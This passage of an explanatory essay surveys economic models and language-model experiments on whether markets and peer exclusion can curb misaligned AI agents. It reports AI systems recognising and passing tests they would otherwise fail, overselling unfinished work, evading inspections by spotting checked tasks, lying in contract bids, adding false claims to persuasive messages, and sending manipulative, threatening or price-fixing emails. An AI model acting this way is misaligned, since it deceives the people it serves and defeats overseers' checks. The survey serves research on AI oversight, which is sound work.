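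This feedback allows the same economy to settle in a good state or a bad one, depending on what everyone expects. In Pinter's illustration, a common loss would destroy 99 per cent of output. If everyone expects agents to divert about 3 per cent of their capacity, the chance of a loss is about 14 per cent and firms can expect to keep 86 per cent of their profits. Another unit of capacity is then worth about 0.18 to an agent whether or not the agent diverts it, so agents have no reason to divert more or less than 3 per cent. If everyone expects agents to divert 87 per cent, a loss is almost certain and firms can expect to keep only about 2 per cent of their profits. Another unit is then worth about 0.02 in either use, so agents do divert 87 per cent.

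A third solution, at 35 per cent, is unstable because small errors in what agents expect move the outcome further away from it. Even the good state in this example carries a 14 per cent chance of losing nearly all output, which is an enormous risk. The numbers illustrate how two states can coexist and are not a forecast.

An agent in this model can have a misaligned aim and never act on it. If *ψ* is small enough, the agent gains more from honest work than from even the first unit of diversion, so it diverts nothing, and an observer could not distinguish it from a well-behaved system. In the illustration, this is possible as long as *ψ* is no higher than 0.020. But between about 0.017 and 0.020, the economy can also settle into heavy diversion with the same agents, so their good record depends partly on the economy around them. Above about 0.027, only heavy diversion remains, so raising *ψ*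 by less than a fifth from the illustration's 0.023 would eliminate the good state.

### Paying for better checks

In Pinter's model, firms can buy verification of their agents' work, such as hidden tests that make it harder to earn credit for code that only appears to work. Verification lowers *ψ*, so an agent that faces more checks diverts less.

When every firm buys more verification, though, part of the benefit disappears. Agents do more useful work, so firms compete for employees and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI less profitable, which weakens the agents' reason to do honest work. If there were no risk of a shared loss, firms would spend slightly too much on verification, because each ignores its effect on wages. But verification also protects other firms when there is such a risk, so firms may spend too much or too little.

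Pinter gets a clearer result when firms pay for verification by buying less AI. Human welfare rises if firms jointly shift a little more spending from capacity to verification than they would choose on their own. Better control makes up for the smaller stock of AI, so a small shift hardly changes useful output but reduces both diversion and the risk of a common loss. Firms have too little reason to make this shift alone because each treats the common risk as something it cannot affect.

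Pinter finds that putting more firms under one provider can raise or lower diversion. A single provider that ran the agents at many firms would affect the common risk, and would take into account that diversion endangers all its clients but also holds down their wage bills.

Pinter used language models to estimate how large these effects might be. He collected three assessments from each of four models, based on a hypothetical 10,000 software firms over one year. The assessments estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10 per cent, and how much income would survive. With the central estimates, the economy has only one possible state. Agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, and the annual chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent.

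This is weak evidence that diversion is low in reality. Pinter notes that low diversion without common risk was largely an input, so his model adds only the finding that the risk feedback barely increases it. He could not verify which versions of the AI models had answered, and he had to choose several parameters himself, including how quickly diversion loses its appeal. The AI models' more pessimistic scenarios included two with common-loss probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent, and a combination of values from within one AI model's ranges brought back the multiple states. The twelve answers may also share errors, since the AI models learned from much of the same text. A misaligned model would also be an unreliable source on how often misaligned models misbehave.

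In Pinter's model, firms cannot switch to a provider whose agents divert less, so his results don't show whether better agents would replace misaligned ones. He suggests studying this in future work.

### Rival advisers with different faults

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* does give users a choice of systems, all of them misaligned. Its hopeful result depends on whether their faults differ.

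In its main example, a doctor consults several AI models about treatment. Each model wants patients to recover but also favours the drugs of the company that made or sponsored it, so none fully shares the doctor's aims. But every drug has one manufacturer, so the other models' bias against a drug offsets one model's bias in favour of it. If all the manufacturers take part, the average of the models' aims exactly matches the doctor's.

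The paper's general condition is that some weighted average of the systems' aims comes close to the user's. The weights cannot be negative, and nobody has to know what they are. The user's aims then lie in or near the convex hull of the systems' aims, which is the set of all such averages. With two systems, the hull is the line segment between their aims, and each additional system with different aims can enlarge it.

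To see why competition helps, suppose two models advise a doctor, and one overvalues drug A by exactly as much as the other undervalues it. Both withhold some evidence, so the doctor often chooses the wrong drug. If either model revealed everything, the doctor would choose correctly. Because the biases cancel, the models' combined gain from this change would be twice the doctor's own gain, so at least one model would gain by revealing everything. A situation in which both withhold evidence and the doctor does badly therefore cannot last.

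If the average matches the user's aims only approximately, the user loses a little. On a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, if the average is never off by more than 0.02, the user does at most 0.04 worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser. This version of the result assumes that an aligned adviser could have told the user the best action. In another version, the user tries out all the systems and signs a contract with the best one, and the guarantee holds without that assumption.

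Some experiments support the idea that averages can do better than individual systems. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* used one prompt to represent a human's ethical views and reworded it to create up to 100 "AI personas". The personas judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, and the best weighted average of their judgments was substantially closer to the original prompt's judgments than any single persona's were. The same was true when the researchers compared language models' answers to opinion polls with real people's answers. But the reworded prompts are a favourable test, because they were all meant to express the same views and their errors went in different directions.

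Averaging does not remove a fault that every system shares. If all the drug companies would rather sell a drug than have the doctor recommend exercise, every model is biased towards prescribing, and so is any average of them. The same would be true of AI systems that had all learned to flatter their users or to seek more computing power. Since a few companies train the leading models by similar methods, shared faults seem at least as likely as faults that cancel out.

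The advisers in the paper also have very limited opportunities for misconduct. They can only talk, and the user takes the action. Each provider commits to a rule for how its model will answer, and the user knows these rules before choosing how to consult the models. The paper compares this to releasing a model with fixed weights, which users learn about from its past answers. But fixed weights don't guarantee consistent behaviour, because the same model can answer differently when it has evidence that someone is testing it. A user who signed a contract after a trial period would then have chosen the system that performed best in trials, which may not be the one that behaves best afterwards.

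### Systems that behave well while someone is watching

Buyers can reward or punish only the conduct they can see. A misaligned system therefore keeps its market share if its visible work is as good as its rivals'. Competition drives it out only if its aims make it worse at something buyers notice and care about.

Hiding its aims might slow a misaligned system's growth. Suppose concealment takes up part of its capacity, so it grows 2 per cent more slowly each year than well-behaved rivals. Its size relative to theirs then halves about every 35 years. If it instead saves money by skipping checks that nobody verifies, and grows 2 per cent faster, its relative size doubles in about the same time. Whether it gains or loses ground depends on whether hidden misconduct speeds its growth more than concealment slows it, and none of the three models estimates which effect is larger.

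There is already some evidence that AI systems can make their work look better than it is. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that current systems regularly oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have not. It also cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which models recognised that they were being tested and behaved well enough to pass tests they would otherwise have failed. Customers who relied on such tests to choose a system would be paying for its ability to recognise them.

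Rare misconduct is hard for one customer to discover, even when the system does not hide it. If a system misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks, a customer who carefully checks 1,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing. Ten million tasks across the whole market would include about 100 incidents. Whether buyers learn of the misconduct therefore depends partly on whether customers report what they find, and a company may prefer not to disclose that its AI agent deceived it.

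Random checks work better if the system can't tell which tasks they cover. Suppose a system cheats on 1 per cent of its tasks, and inspectors examine 1 per cent of them closely enough to recognise cheating. They will catch it after about 10,000 tasks on average, which a busy agent might complete in days. If the system can tell which tasks they will inspect, it can cheat on the other 99 per cent and keep a perfect record. Inspectors would then have to disguise the checks better or examine the system's internal workings.

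Even good random checks can miss a system that is waiting for one large opportunity because, like the patient cat-food company, it leaves inspectors nothing to find until it acts.

Other AI agents might notice a misaligned system more easily than human customers would, since they could deal with it constantly and inspect its instructions. Chassang's *Interactive Alignment* explores this possibility with a model in which humans have no control and agents observe each other's types before deciding whether to trade. In Ely and Szentes's model, by contrast, people control the electricity but see only noisy readings.

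## Models of partner exclusion: can agents police one another?

Chassang imagines an economy in which AI agents do all the productive work. Humans write the agents' initial principles and control nothing after that. In the October 2026 version of *Interactive Alignment*, half of the agents grow barley and half grow hops, and an agent needs both crops to make beer. Each round, every agent meets a random grower of the other crop, and they trade only if both agree. An agent that trades then divides its beer between humans and its own expansion. Some agents die each round. Those that invested most in expansion are the most likely to win the vacant places, and each new agent inherits the winner's principles.

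Sending beer to humans therefore slows a farm's growth. If a farm sends a share *s* of its beer to humans and trades with a fraction *q* of the partners it meets, then for each unit of beer it could have made, it invests on average

*q* × (1 − *s*)

units in expansion. A type of farmer spreads if it invests more than the population's average.

A selfish farmer sends nothing to humans and trades with anyone. An altruist sends humans a share *s* and trades with anyone. An enforcer sends *s* but refuses to trade with selfish partners. A norm enforcer sends *s* and refuses to trade with selfish partners or with partners who don't enforce the rules themselves.

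If altruists send half their beer to humans, a selfish mutant among them wins new farms at twice their rate, and altruism alone gives them no defence. The question is whether refusing to trade with the mutant can cancel its advantage.

### Why most rules unravel

A population of enforcers can repel a selfish mutant, because the mutant finds nobody to trade with and makes no beer. Altruists can weaken this defense, because they send as much to humans as enforcers do but trade with everyone, including selfish farmers. They grow exactly as fast as the enforcers around them, so nothing removes them, and they may become common by chance. If *s* is 0.5, selfish farmers start to spread once altruists make up more than half the population.

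The enforcers could add a rule against trading with anyone who trades with selfish farmers. This would exclude altruists, but nobody would check whether farmers applied the new rule. A third rule could require partners to apply the second, but nobody would check the third. Chassang proves that every finite chain of such rules fails in the same way. A farmer that drops the last rule loses no partners and may gain some, so the population doesn't return to its original state. Once enough farmers have dropped the last rule, others can drop the one before it without penalty, and so on down to the rule about sharing with humans.

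The norm enforcer escapes this because it refuses any partner that does not share all of its rules, including the rule to refuse such partners. Suppose a small fraction *ε* of the farms are mutants of any one kind. Norm enforcers trade only with one another and invest (1 − *s*)(1 − *ε*), while mutants can trade only among themselves and invest at most *ε*. With *s* at 0.5, norm enforcers grow faster as long as mutants make up less than a third of the population.

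A population of selfish farmers is also evolutionarily stable, because a lone norm enforcer among them would refuse every partner it met and make no beer. Exclusion can therefore preserve a good population but cannot create one from a bad start.

Chassang points out that this is a harder problem than keeping people honest with one another. In a 2003 model of human societies by Boyd and colleagues, the practice of punishing cheats can spread because groups that do it cooperate better and outgrow other groups. By contrast, sending beer to humans does not benefit the farms, so a population that shares faithfully is poorer and would lose to a selfish population that it could not exclude.

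### A hundred farms run by a language model

Chassang also ran the game with real AI agents. OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna made all the decisions for 100 farms, each guided by a "constitution", a short list of principles. The altruist's constitution required it to return at least 50 per cent of its beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. The enforcer also had to reject partners that did not commit to returning at least 40 per cent. In addition to these rules, the norm enforcer had to reject partners that had no trading restrictions or did not require their own partners to be selective.

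Chassang did ten runs for each constitution. In each run, all the farms started with the same constitution and played 100 rounds. Every round, 40 farms died and others replaced them. Each farm also had a 25 per cent chance that the language model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, using only the farm's latest results. Every farm then revised its whole list of principles, for example to record which seeds grew best.

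| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans (units) | Beer made (units) | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |

Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share of their beer than enforcers did, though chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6 per cent of the time. They sent only slightly more beer in total, because nearly a quarter of their possible trades failed and they had less beer to share.

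No constitution kept farms sharing for long. In the last 20 rounds, farms sent humans about 6 per cent of their beer, whichever constitution they had started with. Few farms became openly selfish, but commitments to share grew weaker or more conditional, or were replaced by notes about seeds. Farms were still rejecting many trades at the end, even though the sharing that these refusals were meant to protect had mostly stopped.

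Random rewriting, rather than competition, may be the main cause of this decline. A constitution has ten places for principles, and the rewriting picks one of them at random, so the rule about sharing has a 2.5 per cent chance of being overwritten each round. If an overwritten rule never comes back and a farm without it sends nothing, rewriting alone would cut the share sent to humans from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent by round 90. The average over the whole run would be about 18 per cent, compared with the altruists' actual average of 14 per cent. Chassang reports no run in which farms multiplied at random, regardless of what they invested, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from selection.

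The same doubt applies to the benefit of enforcement. The enforcers' constitutions mention returning beer to humans in two rules, while the altruists' constitutions mention it in only one. Some of the enforcers' better record may come from this repetition, since a farm that lost one rule still had the other as a reminder.

The results were similar with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, where the shares were 17, 25 and 27 per cent. Chassang also ran gpt-5-mini once under each of two versions of the rewriting procedure, and in one of these runs norm enforcers did slightly worse than plain enforcers, at 26 per cent against 28.5. The advantage of any enforcement over none looks fairly solid, but it is less clear that the recursive rule adds a further benefit.

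### What repeated mutation does

The proof that norm enforcers resist invaders assumes a single small invasion with no further disturbance. Real populations are finite and mutations keep occurring, so chance can push the share of selfish farmers past the threshold at which they take over. If *s* is 0.5, selfish farmers need to reach only a third of the population to displace norm enforcers, while norm enforcers need to reach two-thirds to displace them.

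Chassang calculates what this imbalance does over a very long time. He supposes that one farm is replaced at a time, that mutations are rare, and that they are equally likely in either direction. In a population of *N* farms, a single selfish mutant among norm enforcers eventually takes over with probability

1 / (2 − *s*)^(*N* − 1),

and a single norm enforcer among selfish farmers takes over with probability

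((1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*))^(*N* − 1).

With ten farms and *s* at 0.5, the selfish mutant succeeds about once in 38 attempts and the norm enforcer once in 19,683, which is 512 times less often. The population therefore spends 512 times as long in the selfish state as in the norm-enforcing one, and consists entirely of norm enforcers only about 0.2 per cent of the time. In general, this share of time is at most (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1), so it shrinks rapidly as the population grows. It also depends heavily on how much the farms give away. If the ten farms sent humans only a tenth of their beer, they would all be norm enforcers about 28 per cent of the time.

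Assuming equal mutation rates probably favors the norm enforcers too much, as Chassang acknowledges, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

But the "long run" can be extremely long. With 100 farms and *s* at 0.5, a single selfish mutant would take over about once in 3 × 10¹⁷ attempts. The norm enforcers' eventual weight is practically zero, but if mutants were rare, the enforcers could last far longer than anyone would care about. They collapsed within 100 rounds in the simulation because mutants were not rare. Each round, about 7.5 per cent of farms had one of their three rules on sharing and trade rewritten. Chassang chose high rates of death and mutation to speed up the process and save money. How often agents' principles change may therefore matter more than whether their enforcement rule is stable in theory. A developer that regularly restored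 its agents' original instructions would slow the decline, but this requires human control that the farming game leaves out.

### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Norm enforcers do badly when they are in the minority because they give beer away and refuse most of their possible partners. Chassang's solution is a "pragmatic" norm enforcer, which does these things only when enough others do them too.

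In one of his examples, while pragmatic farmers are less than half the population, they trade with everyone and send nothing to humans. From 50 per cent upwards, they refuse to trade with any other type but still send nothing. They start sharing at 85 per cent, increase the amount gradually, and send half their beer once they reach 95 per cent.

Under this schedule, pragmatic farmers never fall behind selfish ones. When pragmatic farmers make up less than half the population, the two types behave identically. When they make up 60 per cent, they find a partner 60 per cent of the time and selfish farmers 40 per cent of the time, and both types invest everything they make. If pragmatic farmers gave away half their beer at this stage, they would invest only 0.3 against the selfish farmers' 0.4 and fall behind. At 95 per cent, they can give away half and still invest more than selfish farmers,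 0.475 against 0.05.

Chassang proves that when mutations are very rare, a population of pragmatic and selfish farmers is entirely pragmatic at least half the time, provided sharing starts late enough. For *s* = 0.5, sharing must not start until pragmatic farmers make up two-thirds of the population. This guarantee is modest, because two types that always grew equally fast would each prevail half the time. For the example above with ten farms, the formula in the proof gives a much higher figure: the population would be entirely pragmatic about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for ordinary norm enforcers. A single pragmatic farmer among nine selfish ones would have about a one in seven chance of taking over.

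The constitution that Chassang tested was more favourable to humans than the one in the theory. Under it, farms were to send 50 per cent of their beer to humans if their trading partner was committed to sharing, and 30 per cent otherwise. Farms also learned what share of all beer had gone to humans in the previous round. If that share was above 40 per cent, they applied all their trading restrictions, and if it was below, they required only that a partner return something.

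These farms sent 33 per cent of their beer to humans, a total of 4,334 units, about a quarter more than either kind of unconditional enforcer. They completed 76.5 per cent of their trades, almost the same as the norm enforcers. Their sharing still declined, but it stayed above that of the other groups throughout. The result is encouraging, but the stability theorem does not cover the constitution that produced it. A farm that sends 30 per cent to humans while surrounded by selfish farms grows more slowly than they do, a problem the theoretical version avoids.

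A serious drawback of the theoretical version is that humans receive nothing while pragmatic agents are few. In the example, they still receive nothing when four farms in five are pragmatic. Chassang argues that a principle that is relaxed in bad conditions may survive where a rigid one disappears along with everyone who holds it. That is a reasonable defence for a company's charitable giving, but people who depended on the farms for food could not wait for enough farms to become pragmatic.

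Pragmatic agents would also be hard to tell from selfish ones. In a small minority, a pragmatic agent does exactly what a selfish one does, so a selfish agent could claim to be a pragmatic one waiting for its type to become more common. And a pragmatic agent needs to know how common its type is. If many pragmatic agents wrongly concluded that they had lost their majority, they would stop sharing, and others might take this as confirmation that the majority was gone. Pragmatic agents are not strictly well-behaved, since they stop doing what humans want whenever doing it would put them at a disadvantage.

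### Customers who compare notes

Customers can also drive out a harmful system by leaving it. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) uses a village with two genies to study when customers would do this. Westly tries to make each villager believe that their wish has come true, whether or not it has. Eastly checks each wish for harm to the wisher and the village, and may grant it, suggest a different one or refuse. Westly represents an AI system trained purely to win approval. Lewis-Sandy presents it as an extreme case, not as a description of any real product.

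Villagers talk about how their wishes turned out. From time to time, one of them compares genies with a neighbour and may switch. What the villagers perceive as Eastly's advantage is

*u* + *d* − *b*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *aq*),

measured in units of Westly's greatest possible exaggeration. Here *u* is how much more useful Eastly is to the wisher personally, and *d* is the value villagers place on the harm it spares others. People who have not yet learned what Eastly is like underrate it by *b*. Gossip can correct a part *a* of Westly's exaggeration, and *q* is the fraction of villagers it has reached.

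In one of Lewis-Sandy's illustrations, Eastly is slightly less useful to the individual, with *u* = −0.1, *d* = 1, *b* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.8. Eastly seems worse by 0.4 if gossip has reached nobody, and better by 0.7 if it has reached everybody. The two genies look equally good when gossip has reached about 36 per cent of villagers.

Gossip spreads further as more villagers use Eastly. If, for simplicity, *q* equals the share who use it, the tipping point is 36 per cent. Below it the village tends to drift back to Westly, and above it Eastly will very probably take over. If the tipping point is above one half, Eastly is not favoured, whatever the size of the village. Raising *b* from 0.3 to 0.8 would be enough, since it moves the tipping point to 56 per cent. Lewis-Sandy finds the same pattern with more realistic assumptions about how villagers respond to gossip. Eastly does well only if gossip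 corrects Westly's exaggeration much more strongly than people underrate Eastly.

In a village that starts with Westly, a few villagers try Eastly by chance, but far too few to reach the tipping point. The expected wait for enough chance switches grows exponentially with the number of villagers who judge independently, and meanwhile the village uses up a fixed stock of resources. A large community may therefore switch to Eastly too late, unless most people there simply repeat what others say. A well-behaved product entering a market with millions of users would seem to face the same problem, though the company selling it wouldn't have to rely on chance, because it could give the product away until enough people had tried it.

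### What the audit measures

Eastly chooses its actions with an internal audit that scores each option for harm from greed, ego, aggression and deceit. The option it picks never scores worse than refusing the wish or granting it as asked. This guarantee holds only under the audit's own weighting of the harms, which may differ from the villagers'.

Suppose the villagers tell Eastly that they value honesty above all, and its audit ends up counting only deceit. Eastly then grants a wish in a way that causes 2 units less harm from deceit, but 3 units more harm from greed, than Westly would have caused. The audit records an improvement of 2, but villagers who care equally about both harms are worse off by 1.

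Whether such a genie spreads depends on how useful it is to individuals. If it is less useful than Westly, villagers don't adopt it and the bad audit does little damage. If it is much more useful (in Lewis-Sandy's examples, an advantage of at least about 0.8 on the scale above), it can take over and harm the village while passing every one of its own audits. Nothing in the model then corrects the mistake, because the villagers no longer have another genie to compare it with. The same can happen with a well-designed audit if the harm appears only after everyone has switched.

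This result is purely theoretical, and real communities have regulators and outside auditors that the village lacks. But it shows that a system can win customers by being useful and pass its own audits while doing the community more harm than the rival it replaces. A separate auditor with different weights would help if someone consulted it before the rival disappeared.

### Hidden types

Chassang's farmers always know what their partners' constitutions say about sharing and trade, which he regards as the most important of his strong assumptions. Anthropic, for example, publishes a detailed constitution for its Claude models, but an outsider cannot easily check that it guides every decision, and a full check might expose trade secrets. Agents could instead judge one another by their past choices.

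The farming game can be used to calculate how reliably agents would have to recognise imitators. Suppose a selfish mutant imitates a norm enforcer, and partners recognise it with probability *r*. It completes a fraction 1 − *r* of its trades and keeps all its beer. Real norm enforcers complete all their trades but send a fraction *s* of their beer to humans, keeping 1 − *s*. The imitator spreads if *r* is less than *s*. When farms send half their beer to humans, partners therefore have to recognise more than half of the imitators to stop them spreading. If norm enforcers also refused one another by mistake a tenth of the time, partners would have to recognise more than 55 per cent.

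Small cheats are harder to stop, as they were in Ely and Szentes's market. An agent that sends 49 per cent instead of 50 grows 2 per cent faster unless partners catch it at least one time in 50. In Chassang's simulation, the rules allowed a larger shortfall. Enforcers returned at least 50 per cent but accepted any partner committed to returning at least 40, so a farm that committed to exactly 40 per cent kept all its partners and had a fifth more beer to invest than one that returned 50.

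Agents that must pass a test before others will deal with them may evolve to pass it without behaving well. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) gives each simulated model a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world, and a deceptive belief scores well but does harm. Models with better scores leave more descendants. About 35 per cent of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive when test scores were uncorrelated with true value, and none were when the correlation was perfect.

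In another version, Eicher drew 10 per cent of the initial beliefs from a deceptive group, and about 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. Selection may explain less of this increase than it seems to, because some beliefs from the other groups could also count as deceptive.

Improving the test's accuracy over time reduced deception but also lowered the models' scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs, when done alone, lowered the models' true value. Combining both measures with mutation cut the deceptive share by almost 9 percentage points without lowering scores. Eicher's models do not trade with one another, so the simulation provides little evidence about exclusion, but it suggests that agents would have to keep improving the tests they use to choose partners.

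Misaligned agents may also turn enforcement to their own advantage. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that misaligned language-model agents competing for rewards exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to get ahead. For instance, an agent might accuse an honest rival of breaking a rule so that others stop dealing with it. Chassang's farmers cannot make false accusations because everyone can see the truth.

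Chassang suggests two ways to improve detection. Like Müller and colleagues, he compares weak safeguards to antibiotics that breed resistance, and he proposes reserving some highly capable models for monitoring so that other agents cannot adapt to them. His second suggestion draws on counterinsurgency, in which governments depend on information from people who live among the insurgents. Developers could similarly train agents to recognise misconduct in others, keep the evidence and report it to humans. Reporting has an advantage over refusing to trade because one report can warn everybody.

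### Self-sufficiency and force

Exclusion works in the farming game because a farm without a partner makes nothing. Suppose instead that it could make a fraction *k* of its normal output alone. A rare selfish farm that everyone refused to partner with would then invest *k*, while norm enforcers, who send a share *s* to humans, would invest 1 − *s*. The selfish farm would spread if *k* were greater than 1 − *s*. If farms send half their beer to humans, exclusion fails when a farm can make more than half its normal output alone. If they send a tenth, it fails only when a farm can make more than nine-tenths alone. Agents can therefore defend a small share for humans much more easily than a large one.

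Chassang accepts that agents cannot discipline one another if production becomes heavily concentrated. A boycott would do little harm to a company whose agents mine the ore, build the machines and run the power stations. He adds that a few companies could supply most of the underlying language models without causing this problem, as long as the agents that use them remain separate and need one another. But agents that share a model may share its faults, like the plotters and the police in the cat-food example.

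The game also has no stage at which a farmer can steal beer, burn a field or threaten a neighbour. Theft has the same effect as self-sufficiency. If a farm that everyone refuses can steal more than 1 − *s* of a normal farm's output, it will outgrow the farms that refuse it. Threats could do more damage, because farmers that still refused to trade with the farm threatening them would lose their crops, and selection would favour those that gave in.

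Leaving out force also rules out the enforcers' most effective penalties. Chassang's farmers can only refuse to trade, whereas a real society can fine an offender, confiscate its property or switch it off. These measures work even against an agent that needs no partners, but they require someone strong enough to carry them out.

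## Does misconduct pay in simulated markets?

The models of prices and boycotts assume that an agent can gain by breaking a rule, and show whether anything cancels that gain. Experiments with language models can measure the gain. In some, researchers copy, train or revise agents according to what succeeds, then check how the agents' conduct has changed. In others, already trained language models run rival businesses for a simulated year.

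### Careless agents that nobody designed

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, such as subtracting one product of five-digit numbers from another. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. If its balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent took its place, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

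In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer and could write as much as they liked. In the other, they paid no fine for wrong answers but paid 1 unit for each token (a short word or part of one) they wrote. Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent where agents paid for errors, and fell from 37 to 10 per cent where they paid for tokens.

The payment rules explain both results. With fines, an agent had to be right four times in five to break even. With token charges, it could make a profit only by using fewer than 100 tokens. The agents in the accurate market ended up using an average of 443 tokens per question, and an agent that used that many in the other market would have gone bankrupt in its third round.

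Neither the agents nor the model that reworded their prompts was trying to produce wrong answers. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and had no information about how they earned money, and the rewording model had no information about the market. Some of the reworded prompts happened to discourage working out the sum, and the agents that received them stayed solvent longer and left more copies. Late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator", while those in the other market included "Double-check your calculations". In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

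Rewording might have changed the agents even without selection, for example if the model tended to make prompts more elaborate. To check this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition with no payments. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise could be due to chance, but if it is real, rewording alone could explain about half of the improvement in the market with fines. Rewording cannot explain the collapse in the token market, where accuracy ended 57 percentage points below the neutral condition. Chassang's farming simulation had no such comparison.

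The token market also complicates the comparison between AI development and dog breeding. People set the market's rules, so in a sense they chose which agents survived, but they selected only for low cost and got inaccuracy as well. Low cost and inaccuracy go together because the model usually gets such sums right only when it writes out the steps. Similarly, a restaurant owner who kept only the cooks who used the least gas would end up serving undercooked food, even though no cook intended to.

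These agents were careless rather than dishonest, and they could not trade with or deceive one another. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of task. It shows that bad work can spread in a market even if no agent intends it, as long as buyers keep paying for answers they never check.

### Training on what audiences like

Sellers can also improve an AI by training it on what customers respond to. *Moloch's Bargain* tests this with two small downloadable models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Gpt-4o-mini played twenty readers with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. Training then taught the model to write more like the version most readers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict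 the readers' comments.

GPT-4o then compared the messages with the source material and flagged false claims. One pitch, for instance, described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
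| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14 per cent is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The social media figures are properly matched. Qwen's posts became more popular, and the share containing disinformation nearly tripled.

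False claims usually became more common as the models became more persuasive, but they can explain only part of the improvement. Llama's sales pitches won 5.9 percentage points more often than an even split, while the share with false claims rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a loss into a sale, the other 5.6 points would have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too vague to count as false. Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful but hardly more successful. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

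Like the simulated readers, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the untrained model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). But neither group ever received a product. A customer who opened the parcel and found a leather watch case could return it and leave a bad review, which would give the seller a reason to train the next model differently.

### Bidders that revise their own instructions

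Agents can also learn from their own defeats. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents compete for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each agent has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and schedule. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only the agents' statements. A second copy of GPT-4o compares those statements with the profiles and counts the false ones.

The six models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, misstated their abilities even when nobody had mentioned deception. When each agent submitted a single bid, between 84 and 94 per cent of these sessions contained at least one false claim. Explicit permission to deceive made false claims more common but had little effect on how often the agents won.

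The agents then reviewed a session and rewrote their own instructions. When permitted to deceive, Qwen3-Max went from winning 12 per cent of contracts to 56 per cent, and it made more false claims than before. Ying and colleagues steered some agents towards honesty and others towards deception. They report that deceptive strategies also worked on new tasks, while honest ones often failed outside the setting where the agent had learned them.

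This is the clearest experimental sign that lying can help an agent win bids, but Qwen3-Max's improvement doesn't measure how much. An agent that reviews a lost bid may also learn to answer the client's requirements one by one, which would help an honest bidder too. Most bids were already deceptive before the revision, so the experiment mostly compares clumsy lying with skilful lying.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their experiment doesn't test whether a few honest newcomers could spread among deceptive bidders. Each agent revised its instructions once, and the researchers did not copy or remove any agents. The client could not ask for references, inspect the work or withhold payment, so a bidder could win a contract by lying and face no penalty afterwards. This resembles the market in Ely and Szentes's model where buyers cannot tell the types apart,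 and the result is similarly bleak.

### What rival shopkeepers write to each other

A more realistic test lets agents deal with the same rivals for a long time. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by Andon Labs, agents (usually four) run vending machines at the same location and compete for the same customers for a year. Each starts with $500, pays $2 a day and goes out of business if it fails to pay for ten days in a row. The agents can set prices, buy stock, and send one another emails, money or goods. Their instructions tell them to run the business profitably, but don't encourage or forbid deception.

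In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,583 emails that 13 models sent to rivals in 20 such years. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or an attempt to coordinate retail prices or divide the market. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulation's records.

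By this standard, 12.6 per cent of the emails were misaligned. The misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulated years and came from 59 of the 79 agents. When models from Google and OpenAI classified the emails instead, the rates were 11.5 and 10.4 per cent. The study covers only emails between competitors, so it doesn't measure how often agents deceived customers or suppliers.

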